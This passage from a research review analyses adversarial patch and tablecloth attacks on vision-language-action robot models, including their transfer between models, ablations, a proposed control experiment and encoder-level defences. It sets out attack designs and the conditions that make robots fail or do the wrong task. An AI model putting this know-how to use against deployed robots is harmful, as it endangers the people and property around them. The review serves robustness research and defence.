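| Grey square | 48.2 | 74.4 | 94.4 |
| Random noise | 49.0 | 67.6 | 94.6 |
| Adapted EDPA | 46.2 | 59.1 | – |
| Adapted UPA-RFAS | 41.5 | 55.9 | 92.9 |
| Joint attack | 33.2 | 46.0 | 93.6 |

On OpenVLA, adapted EDPA did hardly more harm than a grey square. The joint attack was clearly stronger, but the grey square alone caused more than half as large a drop in success. Adapted EDPA was more effective on UniVLA, where success was 8 points lower than with noise and 15 points lower than with the grey square. The difference between these two controls suggests that the effect of occlusion depends on what covers the image.

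#### Which explanations did Pang and colleagues test?

Of three models used to make joint-attack patches, Prismatic-7B, which OpenVLA was fine-tuned from, produced the patches that disrupted OpenVLA most. The other two were LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same Llama 2 language model as OpenVLA but a different vision encoder, and PaliGemma-3B, which differs in both. OpenVLA's success rate was 33.2% with the Prismatic patches, 43.8% with the LLaVA patches and 48.7% with the PaliGemma patches, which were no more effective than noise. A shared language model therefore isn't enough for strong transfer. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the encoder, because the three models also differ in their projectors and training data.

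The joint attack worked equally well when the attacker used images from BridgeData V2 instead of the robot's own setting, leaving OpenVLA at 32.9%.

Pang and colleagues attribute EDPA's weak effect on the ancestor model to poor alignment between image and instruction, but they don't report measuring that alignment. They also argue that their attack does most harm to tasks that require precise localisation, because it lowered success by 27 points more than noise did on the Spatial suite and only 8 points more on the Long suite. But noise had already reduced success on the Long suite to 21.5%, which limited how much further it could fall. In both suites, success was about 40% lower under the attack than under noise.

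The researchers offer two reasons why almost no attack worked on π0.5. Fine-tuning changed many of the parameters it inherited from PaliGemma, so the two models may no longer be similar. π0.5 also produces its actions by flow matching, whose repeated steps may smooth out a disturbance. The researchers didn't vary either factor separately.

One result fits poorly with the first reason. UADA patches made on OpenVLA, which isn't an ancestor of π0.5, reduced π0.5's success rate to 87.7%, and to 82.9% with BridgeData V2. Both rates are lower than any from the attacks on π0.5's real ancestor.

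### EDPA and UPA-RFAS in another group's tests

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, propose an adversarial tablecloth, a 60×40 cm pattern that lies under the objects and stays in view of both cameras. To evaluate it, they also ran EDPA and UPA-RFAS against π0 and π0.5, neither of which the attacker could use to make the patterns. They tested both attacks as ordinary squares and again as tablecloths, all in simulation, with 100 attempts per suite. These are the mean success rates in percent:

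| In the robot's view | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 89.75 | 94.0 |
| Random squares | 72.5 | 86.5 |
| UPA-RFAS square | 63.25 | 83.5 |
| EDPA squares | 49.25 | 68.25 |
| Plain tablecloth | 75.75 | 92.75 |
| Random tablecloths | 56.0 | 86.4 |
| UPA-RFAS tablecloth | 25.25 | 64.25 |
| EDPA tablecloth | 14.25 | 57.0 |
| RefCloth | 13.25 | 49.0 |

EDPA transferred surprisingly well. π0 failed 51% of the time with patches made using OpenVLA-OFT, more often than when Xu and colleagues attacked it through its own encoder. Part of the difference is that random patches also did more harm in these tests, lowering π0's success rate by 17 points instead of 5. Beyond the effect of random patches, EDPA lowered π0's success rate by 23 points here, compared with 27 in Xu and colleagues' tests. π0.5 lost 18 points beyond the effect of random patches, so a patch can affect it after all.

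The UPA-RFAS square had much less effect than EDPA's squares. On π0.5, success was only 3 points lower with it than with the random squares. But the conditions favoured EDPA. Its squares were 57 pixels wide instead of 50, and it had a separate one for each camera. UPA-RFAS used one design for both cameras, and that design was made using OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera. The random squares were placed in the same positions as EDPA's, so there was no separate control for UPA-RFAS.

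The tablecloth comparison is fairer because both attacks started from the same model, images and number of updates. EDPA still did better than UPA-RFAS, although Liu and colleagues had to leave out UPA-RFAS's attention loss. Pang and colleagues found that UPA-RFAS did better when both attacks had access to only the ancestor model, so neither attack is reliably stronger.

RefCloth's own loss uses no text. It moves the vectors that the source model uses to compute its actions, whatever the instruction. On π0, RefCloth was hardly better than EDPA's tablecloth. On π0.5, RefCloth beat EDPA by an average of 11 points across four training seeds, but the two were level on one seed.

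The simulated robot sometimes completed the wrong task. In two attempts that Liu and colleagues had selected in advance, the robot, controlled by π0.5, put milk in the basket instead of ketchup and a green bottle instead of soup. An attack whose loss contains no text can therefore make a robot appear to have misunderstood its instruction.

### Why the results differ so much

The measured effect of the same attack can vary widely between studies. EDPA caused OpenVLA to fail every attempt in one set of tests, but in another it was barely more effective than a grey square.

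#### Access and fine-tuning

Much of that contrast comes from how closely the attacker's model matches the victim. EDPA raised OpenVLA's failure rate above that of noise in the same study by 53 percentage points when the attacker had the fine-tuned encoder, 28 with the base model's encoder, and 3 with the ancestor's. The three figures aren't strictly comparable, because the last comes from a different group, which placed the patch at a random position in every attempt.

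Xu and colleagues' comparison of base and fine-tuned models is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning itself protects a robot. It changes only the attacker's encoder and keeps the victim, its cameras and its action head the same. When the attacker used the base model's encoder instead of the fine-tuned one, EDPA's advantage over noise fell by about half on OpenVLA, by more than two-thirds on OpenVLA-OFT and by more than four-fifths on π0.

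The good transfer from OpenVLA-OFT to π0 in tests by Liu and colleagues is an exception. They note that the two models share SigLIP visual representations. Both had also been fine-tuned on LIBERO, so they may be more alike than a model and its own base version. Against X-VLA, which has an unrelated vision encoder, the RefCloth pattern from OpenVLA-OFT reduced success only from 97.7% to 91.4%.

#### Occlusion and placement

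Anything in the camera's view can hide an object or confuse the model, even without an adversarial pattern. *LIBERO-MOR* tested ordinary occlusion at three levels of severity, and success fell to 41.5%, 17.5% and 7.5% on OpenVLA-OFT and to 62%, 45% and 21.5% on π0.5. Without knowing the cause, a reader could mistake the lowest of these rates for the result of an attack. By comparison, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded at least 65% of the time under shadows, and π0.5 succeeded about 75% of the time under changes in brightness.

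An unoptimised square lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 21 points for Xu and colleagues, 20 for Pang and colleagues and 16 in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, but only 5 for Lu and colleagues. Lu and colleagues chose positions in advance so that the square wouldn't cover any objects, while Pang and colleagues placed theirs at random. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may occasionally have covered something important.

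Placement affects how much a square of random colours disrupts FastWAM, a robot model that also predicts how the scene will change. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a 25 cm square under an object used in the task reduced the success rate from 95.5% to 62.3%. In *TAPDreamer* (2026), the same model still succeeded about 90% of the time with random squares in a corner of the image. The squares may have differed in visible size as well as position.

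Both studies show that an effective attack may become much less effective when the patch's placement or the target model changes. With a UPA-RFAS patch under an object, FastWAM's success rate was 48.8%, compared with 62.3% for the random square. On the Spatial and Goal suites, the two rates were within three percentage points. TAPDreamer's patches reduced success to zero when optimised for a particular corner, but moving a finished patch to another corner brought success back to between 93.5% and 95%.

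An attack optimised for one fixed position has a large advantage over one that must work anywhere, as in Pang and colleagues' tests. A sticker on a real table would be unlikely to keep that advantage, because small changes in the camera's position would move the sticker within the image.

#### Cameras

Xu and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA-OFT and π0 resist attacks better than OpenVLA because they have a second camera. They didn't test this by removing a camera, and the models differ in many other ways.

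In *RefCloth*, Liu and colleagues tested π0.5 on the Object suite and varied which camera views showed the adversarial pattern. With a plain tablecloth in both views, π0.5 succeeded 98% of the time. Success fell to 88% with the pattern in the main view only, 75% with it in the wrist view only, and 34% with it in both. The drop with both views was much larger than the other two drops combined.

A clean second camera view helps, but neither robot in Xu and colleagues' experiment had one, because both views contained an adversarial patch. Their models could still have benefited from the uncovered parts of the two images, but this is weaker protection. The cloth in the tablecloth test also covered far more than a small square does. In the Object suite, it typically filled about 12% of the main view and a third of the wrist view.

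#### The action head

Flow matching might explain π0.5's resistance, since OpenVLA doesn't use it, but it can't be a general defence. π0 and π0.5 both use flow matching, and the RefCloth pattern reduced their success rates to 13% and 49% even though the attacker had neither model.

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly on X-VLA, which also builds its actions over repeated steps. They optimised a tablecloth using only the model's vision-language part, and the success rate fell from 97.7% to 19.3%. Repeated steps don't remove a disturbance in the visual vectors if it is large enough. They might still absorb small disturbances, such as those from a patch made on a distant ancestor of the attacked model.

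π0.5 may simply be more robust to visual changes of any kind. In Pang and colleagues' tests, a grey square cost it 2 points, compared with 21 for OpenVLA. Smoothing in the action head could contribute to that, but so could better training data or the second camera.

#### Patches that look like robot arms

Xu and colleagues noticed that their adversarial patches tended to resemble a robot arm, more so for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT than for π0. They propose that the encoders have overfitted to the arm, which appears in almost every training image from a fixed camera. π0's robot training included wrist-camera images from the start, while OpenVLA-OFT's included them only during fine-tuning. This would explain why π0 was the most resistant of the three.

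Other work gives this idea some support. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports that a UADA patch produces strong robot-like features at its location in the encoder's output, and that UPA-RFAS has a similar effect. Lu and colleagues had claimed that their patch avoids imitating objects, but they based this on how the patch looks. According to Pang and colleagues, the attack in *VLA-Hijack* (2026) deliberately exploits the same weakness, on the premise that a robot must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement.

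These findings concern how the encoder represents the patches, and they don't establish that overfitting to robot arms explains why one model resists the patches better than another. Xu and colleagues could have tested this explanation by pasting an ordinary picture of a robot arm into the scene. If the picture did much more harm than noise to OpenVLA but not to π0, their explanation would be much stronger.

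## Whether the broken alignment causes the failure

According to Xu and colleagues, EDPA's adversarial patch works by disrupting the match between the image and the instruction, which interferes with the robot's understanding of what it should do. A simpler explanation is that the patch damages the visual features, so the robot can't see its surroundings properly and fails regardless of the instruction.

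The alignment explanation needs four things to be true:

1. The model's output depends on matching image regions to words.
2. Cosines between patch and word embeddings measure that match.
3. Raising the loss breaks the match and doesn't merely damage the image features.
4. The broken match is what makes the model fail.

Captions can't support the argument that broken alignment causes the failure. A prompt such as "Describe the image" names nothing in the picture, so its words have no image regions to match. Yet captioning scores fell by more than 90% when Mei and colleagues attacked only the vision encoder. Questions name things, but QAVA did nearly as much damage to InstructBLIP with one irrelevant question as with the 50 real ones. The argument is most promising for robots, because their instructions name objects they have to find.

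### Whether robots use their instructions

On LIBERO's Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene, the models clearly use the instruction. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports 500 attempts per model on this suite. Given the instruction for a different task, the models completed that task in 76% to 99% of attempts and never completed the original one. With an empty instruction, every model succeeded less than 10% of the time.

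Some of these models ignore the instruction when the scene identifies the task. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, also swapped instructions between tasks. OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction in 97% of attempts when only the instruction identified the task, but in none when the layout of the objects identified it. With such layouts, π0.5 followed the swapped instruction 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time.

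*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that a blank instruction left OpenVLA-OFT's performance on the Object suite largely unchanged. It reports a significant drop only on the Long suite. This is hard to reconcile with the Goal results above, because a blank instruction doesn't specify which of the ten Goal tasks to do. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot given the instruction "xxx" made nearly the same movements as one told to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the experimenters removed the salad dressing from the scene, the robot reached for the empty spot where the dressing usually stood.

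*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead cut connections inside the model. Some runs blocked attention between the image and instruction tokens, and others stopped the action from attending to the instruction or the image. The table gives the success rates in percent, from 200 attempts per suite. It also includes a result from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), in which a modified π0 received a generic command such as "do something" instead of its instructions.

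| Model and intervention | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no intervention | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| π0.5, image and instruction separated | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, separated, and action can't read the instruction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |
| Modified π0, generic command | 79.0 | 96.2 | 5.4 | 69.4 |
| OpenVLA, no intervention | 75.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
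| OpenVLA, image and instruction separated | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, action can't read the image directly | 44.0 | 32.5 | 16.0 | 1.0 |

When π0.5's image tokens and action are both cut off from the instruction, the instruction cannot affect the robot's movements. The model still completes about 70% of Spatial and Long tasks, but only 10.5% of Goal tasks, about what a robot would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

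OpenVLA's zeros are weaker support for the alignment explanation than they seem, because they could also come from lost visual information. When the action can't read the image directly, OpenVLA still completes 44% of Spatial tasks, so a good deal of visual information must reach the action through the prompt. Separating the image from the prompt removes that information too. Blocking attention can also cause failures in itself. π0.5 completes no Long tasks when its image and instruction are separated, but it completes 71.5% when the action is also prevented from reading the instruction, so losing the instruction can't by itself explain the zero.

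EDPA also causes failures on tasks where the instruction hardly matters. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate was 36 percentage points higher under EDPA than with random noise. If the model ignores its instruction there, as *LIBERO-Plus* indicates, breaking the match between image and instruction can't account for the difference. On Goal, the difference was 76 points, so a broken match could still explain some of the failures there.

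### What a higher alignment loss shows

The low patch-word cosines in clean LVLMs already cast doubt on whether cosines at the input measure how well image and text match. Shi and colleagues applied centred kernel alignment (CKA) to OpenVLA itself. CKA measures whether inputs with similar image vectors also have similar text vectors. Unlike cosine similarity, it doesn't require the image and text vectors to share a space.

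OpenVLA's image and text vectors were often only weakly aligned in the middle layers by this measure. Yet OpenVLA failed completely when Shi and colleagues separated the two, while π0.5 still completed most Spatial and Object tasks. Similarity between two sets of vectors is evidently a poor guide to how much the model relies on the connection between them. Shi and colleagues also pooled each image into one vector, so their CKA scores don't measure whether the word "bowl" matches the part of the image that shows the bowl.

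Even if the cosines did measure the match, an attack on the image alone can't change them without also changing the visual features. For a clean patch embedding p, its attacked version p′ and a word w,

$$\big|\cos(p,w)-\cos(p',w)\big|\;\le\;\left\|\frac{p}{\|p\|}-\frac{p'}{\|p'\|}\right\|=\sqrt{2-2\cos(p,p')}$$

EDPA's alignment loss averages the left side, and the right side is how far the patch embedding has moved once both versions are scaled to length 1. An alignment loss of 0.2 therefore requires the patch embeddings to move by at least 0.2 on average. They can also move that far without producing a loss of 0.2, as the shared shift in the worked example showed. Every image-only attack that achieves a high alignment loss therefore also moves the patch embeddings, and that movement could itself cause the failure.

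Changing the instruction can break the match between instruction and scene while leaving the visual features at the model's input intact. With swapped instructions on the Goal suite, the robots fail the original task every time, so a mismatch can make a robot fail. But those robots usually complete the new task they were given. This is a very different kind of failure from the one Tang and colleagues observed under UADA, where the arm barely moves.

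### VLA-Fool's misalignment attack

Yan and colleagues make the strongest claim, that breaking the match between vision and language is "sufficient and necessary to induce action failure". Their attack on a fine-tuned OpenVLA maximises the misalignment loss without using the robot's actions, and it produces average failure rates of 95.6% to 100%.

It isn't clear what these failure rates measure. The table's columns are the four LIBERO suites, as for the other attacks, but the four misalignment rows are also named after the suites, and each row has no entry for the suite it is named after. Of the twelve failure rates given, eight are 100% and none is below 90%.

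Yan and colleagues don't define the rows. They might have made the attack on one suite and tested it on another, but it would be odd to leave out the results for the suite it was made on. They might instead have combined a scene from one suite with an instruction from another, which would explain the missing entries. In that case, the robot may have had to find objects that weren't on the table, and a high failure rate would be very little evidence about the attack.

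The number of attempts is also unclear. Five attempts at each of ten tasks would give 50 per suite, but the table includes a failure rate of 92.86%, which is impossible with 50 attempts. The table has no failure rates without an attack. Yan and colleagues also stopped every attempt after 200 steps, whereas Pang and colleagues allowed 520 on the Long suite. The shorter limit doesn't seem to explain the near-total failure, though, because under one type of image noise the failure rate on Long was only 33%, lower than the 48% that Xu and colleagues measured for OpenVLA with no attack.

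#### Sufficient?

Yan and colleagues don't show that breaking the match between image and instruction is sufficient to cause the failure, because they don't separate it from other kinds of damage. Their attack changes both the image and the instruction, and they report no version that applies the same loss to only one of them. In another of their experiments, changing only the instruction, by adding random code to the end, made the robot fail 82% of the time.

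Changing an instruction's wording can also cause failures, even when its meaning stays the same. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, two neutral words lowered the success rate of SmolVLA, a small robot model, by 62 points. Some of VLA-Fool's text attacks target the match between image and text more directly. When one replaced "the black bowl" with "the one", the robot headed for the right drawer but then grasped the wrong object or moved unsteadily. This example fits the alignment explanation well, but the attack did not change the image.

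Yan and colleagues also mention that the robot occasionally succeeds even when the misalignment loss is at its maximum, if the altered scene and instruction still resemble the intended task. They call this "residual robustness". It counts against their claim, because if misalignment were sufficient to cause failure, the robot would fail every time.

#### Necessary?

Yan and colleagues don't test whether misalignment is necessary for the failure, and some of their results suggest it isn't. An adversarial patch on the robot's arm, optimised only to change the robot's actions, caused 100% failure on every suite. Salt-and-pepper noise, which isn't optimised for anything, caused 85% failure on average. These attacks may also disturb image-text alignment, but the misalignment loss isn't reported for them. If the loss had stayed low while the robot failed, that would have disproved their claim.

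### Attention on the adversarial patch

Xu and colleagues have more direct evidence about what happens inside the model. They placed an EDPA patch in the top-left corner of OpenVLA's camera image and plotted the attention from three words of the instruction to each part of the image, averaged over the attention heads. On a clean image, the attention went to the robot arm and other prominent objects. A square of random noise in the same corner hardly changed this. With the EDPA patch, most of the attention moved to the corner, in both the first and the last layer.

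This comes closer to measuring grounding than any cosine similarity at the input, and the comparison with noise shows that the effect depends on the content of the square. But the evidence covers only a few sampled words in selected images, with no measurement of how often the shift occurs or whether it coincides with failure.

Damaged features would produce the same attention maps. The attention weight a word gives to an image patch depends on that patch's vector, so a patch with an unusual vector can receive high weights from every word, even if the patch is unrelated to the instruction. The redirected attention might therefore cause the failure, or it might be a by-product of the damaged features.

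UPA-RFAS provides a partial test, since one of its losses directly rewards attention to the adversarial patch. When Lu and colleagues removed this loss, the robots' success rate under attack rose only from 61.5% to 62.5%. If diverted attention were the main cause of failure, removing the loss should have raised the success rate more. However, the patch may attract attention even without the loss, and Lu and colleagues don't report how much attention it received.

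### Taking the text out of the attack

#### EDPA's weighting

Xu and colleagues repeated the EDPA attack with α, the weight on the text-free contrastive loss, set to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The two extremes are the most informative because the attack uses only the alignment loss at α = 0 and does not use the instruction at α = 1.

EDPA was effective against OpenVLA at every setting of α. OpenVLA-OFT failed most often at α = 0.2, but its failure rate varied little between settings. π0 failed clearly more often as α increased, so the attack became stronger as the instruction lost its influence.

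Either loss is enough to defeat OpenVLA. This describes the result more accurately than Xu and colleagues' interpretation that both losses contribute. An attack that never uses the instruction can succeed, so targeting the match between image and instruction isn't necessary. The success of the alignment loss at α = 0 is ambiguous because raising that loss always changes the visual features too.

At α = 0, the alignment loss alone can produce an effective adversarial patch for OpenVLA. This also limits Pang and colleagues' argument that EDPA effectively reduces to its contrastive loss on robot data. Their explanation fits π0 better. OpenVLA-OFT's small peak at α = 0.2 is the only sign in this experiment that the alignment loss adds something, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that the peak is meaningful.

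#### UPA-RFAS without each of its parts

Lu and colleagues removed the losses of UPA-RFAS one at a time and tested the resulting "physical" patches on the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT models. The table gives the models' success rates in percent, so higher numbers mean a weaker attack. In the last two rows, the text loss is still present but pulls the patch towards different phrases.

| Version of the attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean |
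|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 97.0 |
| All losses | 69 | 74 | 76 | 27 | 61.5 |
| Without the text loss | 69 | 72 | 81 | 32 | 63.5 |
| Without the L1 loss | 74 | 74 | 77 | 31 | 64.0 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 93 | 63 | 79 | 48 | 70.75 |
| Without either feature loss | 90 | 86 | 94 | 73 | 85.75 |
| Text loss with actions only ("pick up", "open") | 76 | 67 | 94 | 48 | 71.25 |
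| Text loss with directions only ("left", "top") | 72 | 75 | 78 | 75 | 75.0 |

Removing the text loss changed the mean by two points, or 8 attempts out of 400, which could easily be chance. Removing the contrastive loss weakened the attack by more than nine points, and removing both feature losses weakened it by 24.

The text loss may have little effect because it duplicates damage the feature losses already do. The attack without either feature loss is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. It still targets attention and text, but the robots succeeded 85.75% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT had almost exactly the same success rate with random noise squares, although the two groups placed their squares differently.

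Lu and colleagues see the last two rows as evidence that the attack works best when the phrases cover both actions and directions. Compared with the row that has no text loss, however, their chosen phrases improve the attack by only two points, while the alternatives make it 8 to 12 points worse. So the text does affect the finished patch, but mostly by weakening the attack.

The text loss helps most on Goal and Long, by five points each. If broken alignment causes the failure, the text loss should help on Goal, but with 100 attempts per suite, a five-point difference is weak evidence.

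### Suppressing evidence in the middle layers

The alignment explanation could still hold despite these attacks if the model connects words with image regions only in its middle layers, because a loss at the input would then be a poor way to break that connection. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* that image and text fuse in the middle layers, but their attacks on early, middle and final layers differed little in effectiveness.

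Pang and colleagues' evidence-suppression loss is a better test of this reply because it targets the instruction's concepts in a middle layer. They tested this loss alone, their text-free visual loss alone, and the two together, each time using only the public ancestor model. The table gives mean success rates in percent for attacks using images from either LIBERO or BridgeData V2.

| Adversarial patch | OpenVLA, LIBERO images | OpenVLA, BridgeData | UniVLA, LIBERO images | UniVLA, BridgeData |
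|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 49.0 | 49.0 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Evidence suppression | 41.4 | 36.9 | 56.5 | 51.1 |
| Visual loss | 35.5 | 35.3 | 48.1 | 51.7 |
| Both | 33.2 | 32.9 | 46.0 | 46.9 |

Evidence suppression works by itself, and adding it to the visual loss strengthens the attack in all four comparisons. With LIBERO images, adding it lowers OpenVLA's success rate from 35.5% to 33.2%. The consistency suggests that the effect is real, but it is small compared with that of the visual loss.

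On OpenVLA, adding evidence suppression had the smallest effect on the Goal suite, where it lowered success by 0.6 points with LIBERO images and not at all with BridgeData. On Long, it lowered success by 4.4 and 4.8 points, respectively. If the added effect came from breaking the match between instruction and scene, one would expect it to be largest on Goal.

Another difficulty is that patches trained to suppress concepts in BridgeData's photographs of real kitchens and other scenes worked better on LIBERO than patches trained on LIBERO's own objects and instructions. Part of the advantage came from having more images. But with equal numbers of images, the BridgeData patches still did slightly better, with OpenVLA's success rate at 39.2% compared with 41.4% for the LIBERO patches. Pang and colleagues suggest that training on varied images produces a general ability to suppress whatever an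 instruction mentions. General damage to recognisable objects would also explain the result, without any link to the instruction.

Pang and colleagues' experiments with the timing of the two losses fit the alignment explanation even less well. On the Spatial suite, the visual loss alone left OpenVLA at 42.0% success. Adding evidence suppression from the start weakened the attack, raising success to 47.0%. Evidence suppression strengthened the attack, lowering success to 39.0%, only when they delayed it until the visual features had already moved far from their clean values. A version that waited a fixed time without checking the features suppressed more of the evidence than the 39.0% version but caused fewer failures, leaving success at 42.8%.

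All of this concerns what the image tokens represent, since the instruction can't influence them in the ancestor model. The loss damages visual features by removing evidence needed to follow the instruction, although the instruction's words guide which features it damages. Pang and colleagues don't report a run with unrelated words as the concepts, so it isn't known whether even that guidance matters.

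### A control that could decide the question

None of these experiments compares two attacks that move the visual features equally far but differ in whether they change the match with the instruction. An experimenter could make this comparison by editing the patch embeddings inside the model, with no adversarial patch at all. One way is to replace each patch embedding p with

$$p'=p-2\,\Pi_S\,p$$

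where S is a chosen set of directions and Π_S p is the part of p that lies along them. This reverses one part of the embedding and leaves the rest alone. It changes neither the lengths of the embeddings nor the cosines between patches of the same image, so differences between the bowl and the plate survive. Each patch moves by twice the length of Π_S p.

The experiment would have three conditions, with the directions chosen so that the patches move equally far in each:

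| Directions reversed | Cosines with the instruction |
|---|---|
| Those spanned by the words of the instruction | Change sign |
| Those spanned by unrelated words, after removing any overlap with the instruction | Stay the same |
| Other directions, perpendicular to both sets of words | Stay the same |

Suppose the instruction has ten words whose vectors are perpendicular to each other, and a patch has a cosine of 0.07 with each, close to the average magnitude measured in LLaVA. The patch's component along the words accounts for 4.9% of its squared length. Reversing that component turns the patch by about 26 degrees and gives an alignment loss of 0.14. In the other two conditions, the patch turns by the same angle, but the alignment loss is exactly zero.

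If the match between image and instruction at the input matters, the robot should fail more often when the experimenter reverses the instruction's own directions than in the other two conditions, and the difference should be larger on Goal than on Object. Equal failure rates in all three conditions would suggest that displacing the features is enough to cause failure. If the directions from both sets of words caused more failures than the other directions, the model would be sensitive to word-like directions in general, not to the match with this particular instruction.

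This control tests only the match at the input. To test the connection that forms later, an experimenter could apply a finished EDPA patch but let the instruction tokens attend to the clean image while the action prediction uses the attacked one, and then do the reverse. If performance recovers when only the instruction tokens attend to the clean image, that would be consistent with the alignment explanation. It wouldn't be conclusive for OpenVLA, because the prompt also carries visual information to the action prediction. Comparing Goal and Object would again help, since extra visual information should be useful on both suites.

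Experiments could also record which of the ten Goal tasks the robot completes. If its visual features are good and only the image-text match is broken, it should sometimes complete the wrong task, as robots with swapped instructions do. Wrong tasks alone wouldn't prove that the broken match causes the failure, since the RefCloth pattern, which doesn't use text, also produced some. But if the robots almost never completed any of the ten tasks, damaged visual features would be the more likely cause.

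## Defences and how far they hold

Most defences rely on the idea that if damaged visual features are enough to make a model fail, restoring those features should protect it. Only a few try to protect the match between image and text. Some defences retrain the vision encoder so that attacks change its output less. Others act while the model runs, by flagging suspicious images or editing the image or the model's internal vectors.

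Results for any of these defences depend on whether the attacker could design the attack with knowledge of the defence. A defence that stops every attack made for the undefended model can still fail against one made for the defended model.

### Pulling attacked features back

Xu and colleagues defend OpenVLA against EDPA by fine-tuning its visual encoder. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the new one, and v and v′ the clean and attacked images, they minimise the average over many images of

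$$\alpha\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|_2^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|E(v')-E_0(v)\|_2^2$$

The first of two equally weighted terms keeps clean features where they were, so the language model can stay unchanged. The second pulls attacked features back to their clean positions. Training uses every intermediate patch that EDPA produces, and the attack regularly restarts from noise, so the encoder doesn't learn to resist just one pattern.

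The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates in percent before and after fine-tuning. UPA is the variant of UADA that targets the direction of the arm's movement.

| Suite | No attack | Random noise | EDPA | UADA | UPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 17.9 | 34.8 → 19.4 | 100.0 → 39.4 | 98.9 → 65.4 | 99.1 → 46.6 |
| Object | 12.0 → 17.3 | 39.2 → 16.0 | 100.0 → 58.6 | 92.5 → 58.8 | 92.1 → 43.9 |
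| Goal | 26.9 → 22.8 | 37.9 → 23.0 | 100.0 → 73.9 | 98.6 → 91.6 | 98.9 → 68.3 |
| Long | 48.1 → 49.0 | 74.9 → 50.2 | 100.0 → 91.2 | 99.6 → 97.4 | 99.6 → 86.7 |
| Mean | 25.3 → 26.8 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 100.0 → 65.8 | 97.4 → 78.3 | 97.4 → 61.4 |

The defence lowers performance on clean images only slightly, by 1.6 percentage points according to Xu and colleagues and 1.5 according to the table. Random noise becomes almost harmless, so the encoder has learned to disregard an unfamiliar square, but not an optimised one. Under EDPA the robot still fails about two-thirds of the time.

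The defence also helps against the two attacks it wasn't trained on. It works slightly better against UPA than against EDPA, but UADA still causes failure rates above 90% on Goal and Long.

EDPA's remaining effect is largest on Goal, where the failure rate is 51 points higher than with noise. The difference is also 43 points on Object, where the instruction matters much less, so the result on Goal might not mean that the match between image and instruction is still broken.

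Xu and colleagues don't say whether they made new EDPA patches against the fine-tuned encoder. If they reused the old ones, 65.8% probably understates the failure rate that an attacker who adapted to that encoder could cause.

### FARE, TeCoA and their successors

The second term of this objective closely resembles FARE, a defence for CLIP that *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced. FARE uses no text and trains CLIP to give a slightly perturbed image the embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean image. Because the embeddings of clean images change little, a user can replace the encoder in an existing LVLM with the FARE-trained one without retraining the rest of the model.

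TeCoA trains CLIP to match each attacked image to the prompt for its correct class, such as "a photo of a dog", more closely than to the prompts for other classes. This protects image-text alignment directly, but only between whole images and a fixed list of labels.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combine the two ideas. Their method, DAFT, keeps a feature loss like FARE's and adds a loss that uses full captions:

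$$\max\big(0,\;\cos(u',t^-)-\cos(u',t^+)+a\big)$$

Here u′ is the attacked image's vector, t⁺ is its own caption, and t⁻ is the wrong caption closest to it in the batch. The loss is zero once the right caption's cosine with the image exceeds the wrong one's by at least a, which is 0.2 in the paper. For example, if the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 and the closest wrong one 0.20, the loss is 0.10. A very different caption with a cosine of 0.05 would give a loss of zero, so the encoder would learn nothing from it. In the paper's experiments, training with the least similar captions left the encoder with almost no robustness.

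They trained each encoder on COCO, placed it in LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked the model's written output with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the average CIDEr score on two captioning datasets and the average percentage accuracy on four question-answering datasets.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 3.1 | 55.3 | 0.4 |
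| TeCoA | 64.7 | 20.9 | 43.0 | 21.3 |
| FARE | 82.7 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 23.6 |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 24.5 |

DAFT's advantage over FARE is about two CIDEr points and one point of accuracy. At 2/255, the feature loss alone gave a caption score of 39.2, the caption loss alone 30.1, and the two together 41.5. The results were similar for attacks on robots, where feature losses caused most of the damage and text losses added little.

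Wang and colleagues argue that FARE falls short because the most advanced attacks exploit image-text alignment. Their captioning and question-answering experiments don't test this explanation, because the attacks they use maximise the error in the written output. A better test would compare FARE and DAFT under one attack on features alone and another on alignment.

#### Does protecting the features protect the match?

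A defence that restores every patch embedding to its clean value also restores the image-text match at the language model's input. Xu and colleagues' defence therefore protects this match indirectly, to the extent that it works.

FARE's protection is less certain for LLaVA, because FARE stabilises CLIP's whole-image vector, while LLaVA takes the patch tokens as input. TeCoA and DAFT also work with whole images. None of these defences has a loss that compares individual image patches with the words of an instruction.

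#### Larger gains from robust pretraining

Several researchers have tried to improve on FARE while keeping its basic approach. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) replaces FARE's distance with cosine similarity, on the grounds that an attacked image can be almost as far from its clean version as from an unrelated image. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines FARE with TeCoA and reports better results than either method alone.

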